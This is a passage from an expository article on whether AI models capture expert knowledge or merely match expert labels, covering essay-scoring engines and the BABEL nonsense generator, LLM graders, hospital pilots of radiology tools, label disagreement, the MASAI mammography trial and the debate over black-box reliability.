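*r*(engine, one reader) = *r*(engine, official score) × √((1 + *r*(reader 1, reader 2)) / 2)

In set 2, the official score was the first reader's alone, so it needs no adjustment.

| Essay set | Correlation between the two readers | Median engine with official score | Median engine with one reader |
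|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 (grammar, spelling and punctuation) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

After the adjustment, the median engine was about as good as a second reader on sets 1 and 7 and worse on set 2. Perelman is right that the original comparison exaggerated the machines' performance, but he overstates the case that people were more reliable. He points out that the two readers of set 1 matched exactly on 64% of essays, while the median engine matched the official score on 44%. But the readers chose from six scores, while the engines had to predict a total from 2 to 12, which is harder to match exactly.

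### How much of the agreement is length

Page gave length as an example of a useful prox, or measurable stand-in for quality. According to a 1995 Education Week report on his later work, length was useful because raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Perelman argues that length accounts for most of the agreement between scoring programs and raters on short timed essays. In data he combined from College Board reports, a student's study and his own tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, length explained 40–60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours.

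A word count that explains 40–60% of the variance in scores has a correlation with them of between 0.63 and 0.77. The two readers of essay set 1 correlated at 0.73, so on some 25-minute essays a word count might agree with a reader about as well as another reader would. Perelman quotes Attali and Burstein as writing that scoring by length alone could agree with human readers almost as well as they agree with each other, and that "clearly, such a system is not valid". Attali and Burstein built e-rater's features partly to answer this objection, but two ETS researchers later found that they could replace two of those features, "organization" and "development", with the number of words.

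Length can be evidence of quality in a short test, because students who have more to say, or who write more fluently, produce more in 25 minutes, but it is much weaker evidence when everyone has three days. Perelman's figures come from different students and tasks, so time may not explain the whole decline. Length also doesn't explain all the agreement between programs and teachers. In Page's first trial, it accounted for about 10% of the variation in grades (0.32 squared), while the full set of proxies accounted for half.

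### The scores of meaningless essays

Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator in 2014 to show that essays could earn high marks through the proxies alone. Perelman (2020) says in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that this took them four weeks, meeting once a week. The program takes one to three keywords and produces about 500 words of nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay opens "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." All four scoring engines the team could access gave the program's essays high scores.

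To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use an ETS practice website for the GRE that accepted essays of up to 1,000 words. He mixed the paragraphs of pairs of essays generated from the same keywords. Of the 38 essays he submitted, none scored below 4 on a scale of 1 to 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. The essays also had rare words throughout, so the test doesn't show how much of the score came from length.

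A model that gives nonsense essays high scores cannot be judging meaning as a reader does. Those scores are weaker evidence about how it marks ordinary students, because no student writes like this. In ETS's own experiment, replacing 5% of the words with longer and rarer ones raised scores only modestly, but that is just ten words in a 200-word essay.

ETS researchers later developed a flag for essays generated by BABEL. Perelman replies that no student could run the generator during an exam, and that the flag would probably miss a student who had learned to pad sentences and use rare words. He adds that even the updated e-rater gave the flagged essays moderate to high scores. On one task, which probably asked foreign students to compare two sources, nearly all the nonsense essays scored 5.

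### Language models as graders

A user can give a language model an essay and a scoring guide and ask for a mark, without supplying a list of proxes. This removes one route to a shortcut, since the model need not be fitted to a particular group of raters, but it doesn't show which parts of the essay affect the mark.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most studies reported values above 0.30. The range is wide partly because some researchers reported only their best result and others an average across models or prompts. For comparison, *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.745 between human raters on ASAP 2.0, a public collection of student essays. In *Assessing the Reliability and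 Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), the kappas for university students' essays were between −0.04 and 0.02, no better than chance.

A low kappa can come from strictness alone. Suppose a model ranks every essay exactly as teachers do but marks each one a point lower, and the teachers' scores have a standard deviation of one point. The correlation is 1, but the weighted kappa is only 0.67. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models tended to give lower marks than human raters. A school could correct such an offset by adjusting the marks.

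The same paper checked whether the models favoured long essays. On ASAP 2.0, human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with word count, and model scores were less closely tied to length. If a grader's marks had no correlation with length, their correlation with these human scores could not exceed √(1 − 0.71²), or about 0.70. A model that learned to favour length could exceed that limit, whether or not the longer essays were better. A developer who chose between graders only by their agreement with human scores might therefore pick the one that copied the raters' preference for long essays.

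Human scores can contain other unwanted patterns. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) ran the baseline test that Geirhos and colleagues recommend, predicting essay scores from students' demographic details without using the essays. For one essay question, the predictions agreed with the human scores at a kappa of 0.81, so a grader with the same kappa on that question has not been shown to use the writing. The result doesn't prove that the raters were unfair, because groups such as students still learning English may also differ in how well they write it.

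A correlation between length and score does not show whether adding words would raise an essay's score, because longer essays may also be better. To find out, researchers have to hold the content fixed. They can score an essay, pad it with sentences that add nothing, and score it again. They can test vocabulary the same way, by substituting fancier words while keeping the argument.

Language models also judge answers by choosing the better of two, and the order of the answers may influence the choice. Swapping the answers shows whether it does. In a hypothetical test, a judge might prefer answer A in 70% of trials when A comes first and in 40% when it comes second. The order accounts for the 30-point difference, and A's average of 55% better reflects how the judge rates its content. High agreement with human judges would not reveal this effect if those judges also tended to favour the first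 answer, or if the better answer usually came first.

### Writers who aim at the stand-in

Supporters of automated scoring argue that the stand-ins work because people who write fluently also tend to handle complex ideas well. They also point out that human raters' standards can drift over time. ETS acknowledged in 2013 that there was little published research on raters' thought processes. It is hard to fault a program for scoring on different grounds from human raters if nobody knows the raters' reasons well, but readers would still agree that an essay should make sense.

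The strongest protection against machine scoring errors is to have a person score the essay too. In 2014, ETS described a GRE procedure in which one person scored the essay and its scoring program, e-rater, checked that score. If the rounded e-rater score differed from the human one, a second person read the essay. A nonsense essay from the BABEL generator would get a very low score from the first reader and a high one from e-rater, so a second person would read it and the student would not get a 6.

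Rereading essays when the two scores disagree works less well for features that sway both graders. For example, a padded essay that deserves a 4 might get a 5 from both e-rater and a human reader who favours length. The scores agree, so nobody reads the essay again.

Essay grading differs from radiology mainly in that students can change their essays to get a better score, which patients can't do with their X-rays. In the earlier example with two features, the shortcut stopped being useful when the model was moved to a hospital where it no longer followed the label. Students can weaken the link between a shortcut and essay quality without any such move, because they have a reason to learn what raises their scores. Suppose a program gives one extra point for every 200 words. If every student adds 200 words of padding, all the scores rise but the ranking stays the same. If only students who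 can afford coaching add the padding, they move ahead of equally good writers.

There is some evidence that coaching affects real scores. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools there have students memorise long passages, which human readers may recognise as off topic but e-rater credits as well-structured prose. Perelman also attributes the gap to e-rater missing many errors with articles such as "a" and "the". The gap therefore doesn't prove that students were writing to suit e-rater.

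If a validation study uses essays from students who had no reason to aim at the proxies, it cannot show whether the program's scores still match human grades once students do. To find out, a testing organisation would need to have people who cannot see the program's scores regrade essays written after students and coaches had learned how the program works.

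## What happened when hospitals tried the tools

In the medical studies described so far, researchers chose the models and designed the tests. A hospital considering a tool has only the developer's score, the published papers and whatever trial its own staff have time to run. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed such decisions for eleven months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside. They observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 interviews and collected data on 23 managers, most of whom also read scans daily or weekly.

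The managers picked five tools with high reported scores, and the hospital then tried each on its own cases. None met expectations. The paper describes these pilots through the managers' remarks and gives no scores, so readers can't tell how far each tool fell short.

| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
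| Brain tumour outlining | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One expert's outline, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outline |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 conditions | Readings by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's reading |

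For the two breast tools, the hospital's labels were weaker evidence than the developers' labels. Only one radiologist had read each case, so when a tool disagreed, the radiologist may have been wrong. One manager said the mammogram tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. The hospital could not tell what benefit either tool would bring, and the future of both was unclear when the study ended. The other three tools moved towards use.

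### Bone age

A child's hand X-ray shows how mature the bones are, and doctors who treat growth disorders compare this "bone age" with the child's real age. A radiologist estimates bone age by finding the closest match in an atlas of standard hand X-rays. Radiologists use different atlases and methods, even within one hospital, and further tests can do little to settle which estimate is right. The same radiologist may also give the same X-ray a different age on another day.

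The developers had tested the tool only at their own hospital. In the pilot, its answers often differed from the average of Urbanside's two radiologists, and one manager said the results were "far more discrepant" than he had expected. He wondered whether Urbanside's radiologists had learned a different standard from the one used for the tool's labels. Suppose the developers' atlas gives ages six months higher than Urbanside's. A tool that copied its labels perfectly would be six months off for every child at Urbanside, but would still rank the children in the right order.

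The managers then began to doubt their own readings. One said she didn't know how consistent she was or how much her colleagues agreed with her, so she couldn't say whether their opinions were a good way to train and test a machine. They still went ahead, because the field had no settled method and they hoped using the tool would help them study and improve their own.

### Outlining brain tumours

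The second tool used four kinds of MRI image to outline the whole tumour, its core and the part of the core that brightens with contrast dye. Doctors could use the outlines to measure a tumour's volume and see whether it was growing. The tool had won an international competition, but one of the managers called its outlines of Urbanside's own scans "atrocious". The outline included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

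Including the scalp in a tumour outline is a mistake under any standard. The developers had used research scans that were cleaner than routine ones, which may explain the mistake. But when the managers looked at an outline by their own expert, they found it patchy in the core of the tumour, and they described very different ways they would each have drawn it. The outline was acceptable under the department's protocol, and one manager concluded that the protocol might not be a good standard.

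Small differences like these have a large effect on the score. If two experts outline the same spherical tumour, one with a radius of 10 mm and the other 11 mm, the Dice score, which measures their overlap, is 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,331), or 0.86. The tool's reported scores ran from 0.79 to 0.91, so part of its shortfall from 1 could come from small differences in where experts draw the edge. The managers went ahead with this tool too, because they thought their current way of measuring tumours was worse.

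### Evidence the tools never received

Looking for explanations, the managers compared the information the tools used with what radiologists use. The ultrasound tool based its diagnosis on two cropped images, while doctors also consider the patient's clinical details. The managers found that the radiologists who read the mammogram tool's test cases had not seen the patients' earlier mammograms. The developers had left these out so that people and software would have the same evidence. In ordinary practice, radiologists regard failing to look at earlier images as malpractice.

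The paper treats these readings as the tool's labels, but it also lists biopsy results as the labels. The missing images may therefore matter most for the comparison with radiologists, whose AUC was 0.11 lower than the tool's. The radiologists might have done better with the evidence they normally have.

Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish experts' "know-what", the answers they give, from their "know-how", the practices they use to reach an answer under uncertainty. A label records only the know-what. The researchers argue that methods for explaining a model's output would not fix this, because the problem is in the labels. They want experts to keep the final decision where knowledge is very uncertain.

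The study is good evidence that labels can leave out much of what experts do, but it isn't evidence that any of the five tools used a shortcut. Lebovitz and colleagues report no test for one, and the disappointing results could have other causes, as they could at any new hospital. The study covers one hospital and tools from 2019, but the problem with the labels doesn't depend on how good the software is.

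### How disagreement limits the score

If experts disagree, even an ideal model cannot match all their labels. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call a certain kind of X-ray positive and 40% would call it negative. If one randomly chosen radiologist supplies the label, a model does best by always answering "positive", which matches the label 60% of the time. A second radiologist would match it 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the label is instead the majority vote of five radiologists, it is positive 68% of the time, so the model's match rate rises to 68% and the radiologist's to about 54%.

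| Radiologists who hold the majority view | Source of the label | Best possible model matches | Another radiologist matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | One radiologist | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | Majority of five | 68% | 54% |
| 95% | One radiologist | 95% | 91% |
| 95% | Majority of five | 99.9% | 95% |

In the first two rows, a model beats a radiologist by 8 points or more just by giving the most common opinion every time. It doesn't need to detect anything the radiologist misses.

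Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, examine how such labels affect claims that a model is as good as a doctor. They use the split within a panel to estimate how another expert would vote. If three of five radiologists chose the majority answer, another radiologist's expected accuracy on that case is 60%. On 100 such cases, a radiologist would get 60 right on average, compared with 50 for a coin toss, and would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 right. If nine out of ten experts agree on each case, the chance of getting at least 80 right rises to 99%.

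They tested this on the CheXpert test set, using the majority answer of its five radiologists as the label. Three other radiologists and three general-purpose models answered the same questions. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Gemini 3, and the average accuracy of the three radiologists.

| Finding | Panel's agreement | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
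| Support devices | 4 of 5 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| Support devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 72% | 98% |
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 63% | 66% |
| Enlarged heart | 4 of 5 | 196 | 72% | 79% |
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 91% | 98% |

For support devices, the model trailed the radiologists by 5 points in cases where the panel was split and by 26 where it was unanimous. A test of only split cases would have made them look about equally good. The model was much worse at a task radiologists find easy, but this was visible only in the cases with reliable labels.

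The paper's most striking result, for an enlarged heart, is weaker evidence. It uses F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive cases caught. Over all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists scored 0.68. On the 162 unanimous cases, the scores were 0.35 and 0.70. But by the published rates, only six of those 162 X-rays were positive. Gemini 3 scored low because it caught four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms.

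Elangovan and colleagues advise researchers to report results separately by level of agreement when overall performance is below 80%. They justify the threshold partly by claiming that a random guesser has a 2% chance of reaching 80% on 30 cases. The binomial formula gives about 0.07%, and 2% is the chance of reaching 70%. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the reasons for separating the results don't depend on it. They also point out that when a third doctor settles a dispute between two others, the label is still uncertain because the third doctor has only added another opinion. If a dataset has only one reading per case, nobody can calculate how uncertain its labels are.

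The meaning of agreement therefore depends on the task. For breast cancer, a biopsy or later follow-up can show whether the radiologist was right, so agreement with radiologists is a rough guide to a diagnosis that researchers can check. For bone age, a model that agrees with experts has matched a convention, and another hospital may follow a different one. Agreement can be low even for ordinary chest X-rays. In the test of vision-language models, the kappa between two radiologists was 0.224. In such cases, researchers can learn little about a model from its mismatch with one radiologist.

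### Tools that gave no reasons

Once a tool is in use, a radiologist has to decide what to do when it disagrees. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent over 500 hours observing how 40 radiologists at Urbanside did this. Three departments used tools, for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age. In each, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result, which came without reasons. The result usually differed from the radiologist's opinion, and this left the radiologists less certain.

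The lung radiologists regularly used their tool's results. The tool circled possible nodules, small lumps that may be cancer, on CT scans. The radiologists zoomed in on the circles, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One doctor examined three marked spots that he had not flagged himself, rejected one and added the other two to his report. The circles did not show why the tool had marked a spot, but the radiologists could check whether a nodule was there.

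The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool's marks. They read images from over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each patient, and the tool often marked areas that they had already judged harmless. When the tool marked nothing, they felt unable to cancel a biopsy on that basis. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area that the tool had not marked, and another radiologist judged the area benign after further images. The tool may have been right, but the study had no long-term record of the patient's health to confirm it.

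The bone age radiologists had the least to check their tool's answers against. The tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, while their atlas moves in steps of one year. When they disagreed with the tool, they looked at the same X-ray and atlas again and rarely changed their minds. Published studies had reported that the tool matched radiologists in over 95% of cases, but at Urbanside its bone age roughly matched theirs in only about a third. Much of the gap may come from how agreement was measured. The published figure is for agreement on whether the child was normal or abnormal, and two readings a year apart can both fall within the normal range.

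The hospital had not installed a feature that could show which parts of the hand most affected the bone age tool's answer. The feature's saliency maps might have settled the radiologists' argument over whether the tool used the wrist bones, although such maps can mislead.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether doctors examine a tool's result depends on how much it reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can consult. The three departments differed in all of these, so the study cannot show which mattered most. It also did not measure whether patients fared better where doctors used the results.

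### Randomised trials in breast screening

One of the managers in the first study objected to judging breast imaging tools by radiologists' opinions, because a missed cancer may take at least a year to become apparent. The Swedish MASAI trial followed women for two years. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

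*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). With more women included, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The software also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

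Finding more cancers at screening is not enough, because some of them might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

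| Outcome | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times that of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set their margin at a rate 20% higher than the control group's, and the whole interval lies below it, so they could conclude that the new method was not meaningfully worse. They could not conclude that it reduced interval cancers, since the true effect might be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the counts (82 against 93), but the difference could be due to chance.

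The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it depends on the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) gives 80.5%. Had the interval cancers stayed at 1.76, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%, even if none of the extra cancers needed treatment. Most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is a reason to think that finding them helped.

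MASAI is much stronger evidence of usefulness than any agreement score, because its main outcome was what happened to the women, not whether the software matched a radiologist. But the trial did not show what the software based its scores on. The scores could depend on signs of a tumour, breast density or some quirk of the mammography machine, and the trial would have counted the same cancers. Randomisation gave both groups a similar mix of women and machines, so such a quirk could not have favoured one group by accident. If a quirk did help the software pick out women with cancer, the benefit would be real in that programme but might vanish in another.

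Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the MASAI trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the software, apparently the one used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version agreed more often with the radiologists but was no better at detecting cancers they had missed. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, which screening had not found, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

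### Useful tools that disagree with radiologists

Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 201,000 German mammograms from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI's prediction matched the radiologists' verdict on only 56% of them. By the published figures, it counted as suspicious about 43% of the mammograms that both radiologists had called normal. Elangovan and colleagues compare the AI with a simulated radiologist who was right 97% of the time, but they simulated that radiologist by picking at random from the same readings that made up the labels, so it could not be wrong where both radiologists agreed.

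*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in the German study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while calling back about the same number of women. The study was not randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain. Still, a hospital that had rejected the software for its poor agreement with experts might have gone without a useful tool.

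A second Swedish trial used software on mammograms that radiologists had already called negative. According to UA.News' *Sweden*, a second-hand report of a paper in *The Lancet*, researchers at the Karolinska Institute ran the software on images from 59,810 women and classed 7.6% of the women as high-risk. They randomly assigned 1,315 of the high-risk women to ordinary screening or the offer of an extra MRI scan. Over 27 months, the rate of late detection (an interval cancer, a larger invasive tumour or one that had spread to the lymph nodes) was 5 per 1,000 women in the group offered MRI and 26 per 1,000 in the other. If the groups were the same size, that is about 3 women and 17 women.

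Among the women the software classed as low-risk, the figure was just under 3 per 1,000. The software had therefore separated women whom the radiologists had all given the same label, so agreement with that label could not have measured its value. However, the MRI scans detected the cancers, and the trial does not show which mammogram features produced the risk score.

England is now running a larger test of AI-assisted reading. Recruitment had begun by 23 November 2026, when CNA reported the launch in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites to take part over three years (*First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). The trial will test whether one specialist using the software can read most mammograms, which two specialists read now. With so many sites, it may show whether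 the Swedish result holds more widely. If the software did badly at one site, researchers could detect the failure from the count of cancers, but they would need other evidence to find the cause.

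## Whether a model must share the experts' reasons

The Swedish screening trial evaluated its software by counting cancers, which did not require knowing which features of a mammogram raised the scores. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough. The *reliability view* is that a hospital needs only careful testing. The *reasons view* is that a correct answer also needs acceptable reasons, because without them we can't know where the answers will stay correct. The *stable-link view* is that the features a model uses must stay tied to the disease in every hospital that uses it, whether or not an expert would recognise them.

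All three are mainly about getting answers right. A model can do this without capturing what experts know, and vice versa.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The reliability view starts from the fact that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. The cardiologist Eric Topol makes the same point about electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. Relying on plausible theories has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this made cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed otherwise. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that clinicians routinely overestimate their own ability at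 diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the view with a theory they call computational reliabilism. Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate chemotherapy doses. On this theory, doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its calculations. The evidence for its reliability comes from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result still holds when the model is changed, the record of past successes and failures, and experts' judgement.

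Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace evidence that a model is reliable. A saliency map is the output of another program, so a doctor who believes the map needs a reason to trust that program, and explaining the second program would raise the same question about a third. The experiment with hospital tags supports them, since gradient maps highlighted the tag almost as much in models that ignored it as in models that used it. But their argument applies much less to a test that edits a drain out of an image and checks whether the diagnosis changes, because that test doesn't rely on an explanation. They end by calling transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their theory doesn't require it.

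The theory has more trouble with shortcuts. It contrasts a reliable process with one that succeeded by luck, but a drain detector's success isn't luck. At the hospital that trained it, the detector consistently gives right answers for the same reason. Whether it counts as reliable depends on whether one considers all patients X-rayed at that hospital or only those without a drain. The same process can be reliable under one description and unreliable under another, which philosophers call the generality problem. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies by institution, and cite the different performance of IBM's Watson for Oncology in New York and Copenhagen.

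Defenders of the reliability view reply that hospitals should treat a model like a drug and use it only for purposes it has been tested for. This is sensible, but someone still has to specify the purpose. A licence for "adult chest X-rays" would cover the untreated patients whom the drain detector misses, and nobody would think to exclude them without first suspecting that the model relies on the drain.

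A reliable result also doesn't settle what to do. In Durán and Jongsma's example, an algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, even though both groups trust the warning and put safety first.

### Pigeons that sorted breast tissue

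Pigeons are a useful test of the reliability view because nobody can ask them for their reasons. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed the birds magnified pictures of breast tissue on a touchscreen. A bird pecked one of two buttons, for benign or malignant. A machine released food if the choice was right, and unlike Clever Hans, the birds had no questioner to watch for cues. Their accuracy rose from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to about 85% in roughly two weeks, and they did nearly as well on pictures they had never seen.

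Removing the colour or compressing the pictures lowered the birds' accuracy modestly, but further training made up the loss, so they were not just responding to the colour of the stain. They also learned to detect microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, on mammograms. When judging suspicious masses, they memorised the training images but could not sort new ones.

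That failure supports the reliability view as much as the successes do, because a test on new images was enough to distinguish a skill from memorised pictures. But the successes are narrower than they look, because success on new images doesn't guarantee success on images from a new laboratory. Networks trained on tissue slides could recognise the hospital a slide came from even after colour correction.

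The birds matched the labels without knowing what a cell is, so agreement isn't the same as having a pathologist's knowledge. A defender of the reliability view can accept this and still value the answers, adding that experts' own skill is partly like the birds' because much clinical judgement rests on associations that clinicians can't spell out. The reliability view is right about this, and a model limited to reasons that experts can state might leave out some of what they know. But a good test record doesn't show whether a model has learned an expert's unspoken skill or a shortcut, such as detecting a drain.

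### What reasons add to a test record

The view that a model must share the experts' reasons is older than today's image networks. William Swartout, a computer scientist who worked on programs that gave medical advice, wrote in 1983 that such a program must be able to justify its advice as a human consultant would. Durán and Jongsma report that Cynthia Rudin would exclude black boxes from high-stakes fields such as medicine.

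The best argument that a model must share the experts' reasons concerns untested cases. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate whether it will carry heavier lorries, while a record of safe crossings covers only the loads already tried. Similarly, a radiologist who diagnoses pneumothorax from the line at the edge of the lung can expect the sign to mean the same thing at another hospital, because air around the lung causes it, not anything the staff did.

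A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows what can go wrong when a model doesn't share the experts' reasons. Models trained to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and that care lowered their death rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% without it, compared with 10% of other patients. A model trained on past records would predict a 5% risk for asthma patients, half that of the others. If a hospital used those predictions to send asthma patients home, 20% of them would die, four times the predicted rate.

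The researchers preferred a model that showed the weight it gave to asthma, so that they could correct it. Supporters of the reliability view answer that the low score was accurate as a prediction of who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested. They are right about the score, but testing would have revealed the problem only if the hospital had withheld care from some patients, whereas a doctor who sees the weight on asthma can recognise the problem at once.

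The asthma example also shows that a model can use the same feature as experts without sharing their reasons. Doctors consider pneumonia patients with asthma to be at higher risk, but the models predicted lower risk for them. A saliency map or a list of important features would show that asthma affected the predictions, but not that it lowered the predicted risk.

How much explanation a hospital should demand is less clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments but still see grounds for fear, partly because being justified in believing a result differs from being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, say their critics' shared worries include whether reliabilism can replace transparency. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that post hoc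 explanations only approximate a model's workings, but argues that they can still make teams of clinicians and software more accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

Of the three views, only the reasons view distinguishes capturing experts' knowledge from matching their labels. By its standard, a pneumothorax model has captured what radiologists know if it responds to the pleural line, but not if it responds to the chest drain, regardless of its score. The view is mistaken if it also says a model must share the experts' reasons to be right, because the experts may have missed something.

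### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, from X-rays. Many patients with mild grades are in pain, and Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than others with the same grade. One explanation is that stress or other causes outside the knee add to their pain. Another is that the standard grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, overlooks damage in the knee.

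To compare these explanations, researchers in 2021 trained a network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, so the training labels came from patients, not experts. They trained it on 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 others. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the work as a case study of software that researchers built to remedy a health disparity, although most of the debate concerns software that creates one.

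The table shows the average gap in pain between groups on a 100-point scale, first without adjustment and then among patients with the same severity according to the radiologists' grade or the network's score.

| Groups compared | Gap, no adjustment | Same radiologists' grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
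| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap, and the network's score accounted for 43%. If the result is sound, a model trained to agree with radiologists would have learned to overlook the same damage they overlook. In a simulation, the share of Black patients' knees that met the criteria for replacement rose from 11% to 22% when the network's score was used instead of the grade.

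The network could also have produced the same results by learning to predict more pain for Black patients in general, since networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Adjusting for its score would then shrink the racial gap even if it had found nothing new in the knee. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and other networks could use X-rays from that collection to identify the clinic and predict which patients avoid beer.

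The researchers checked for this and found that the score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within each group, and they found no sign that it depended on one recruitment site. These checks show that the network had learned more than race, but race could still account for part of the 43%.

Their test of training data is more informative on this point. They trained one network without any Black patients and others on mixed groups of the same size. The first network could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it reduced the racial gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. This is good evidence that it found something real in the image. The mixed networks reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The researchers credit the diversity of the patients,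 and they may be right if some kinds of damage are more common in Black patients. But the mixed networks could also have reduced the gap more because they had partly learned to detect race.

The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, and the researchers couldn't determine which features it used. They also didn't test it at hospitals outside the project. On present evidence, the network is a promising measure of something the grades omit, and the researchers could develop it only because they stopped aiming for agreement with radiologists.

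### Features that stay tied to the disease

Under the stable-link view, the knee network would be acceptable if its features also track pain in other patients. Emily Sullivan makes a related argument about science in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She says that what people can learn about the world from a model depends less on seeing inside the model than on evidence connecting it to its subject.

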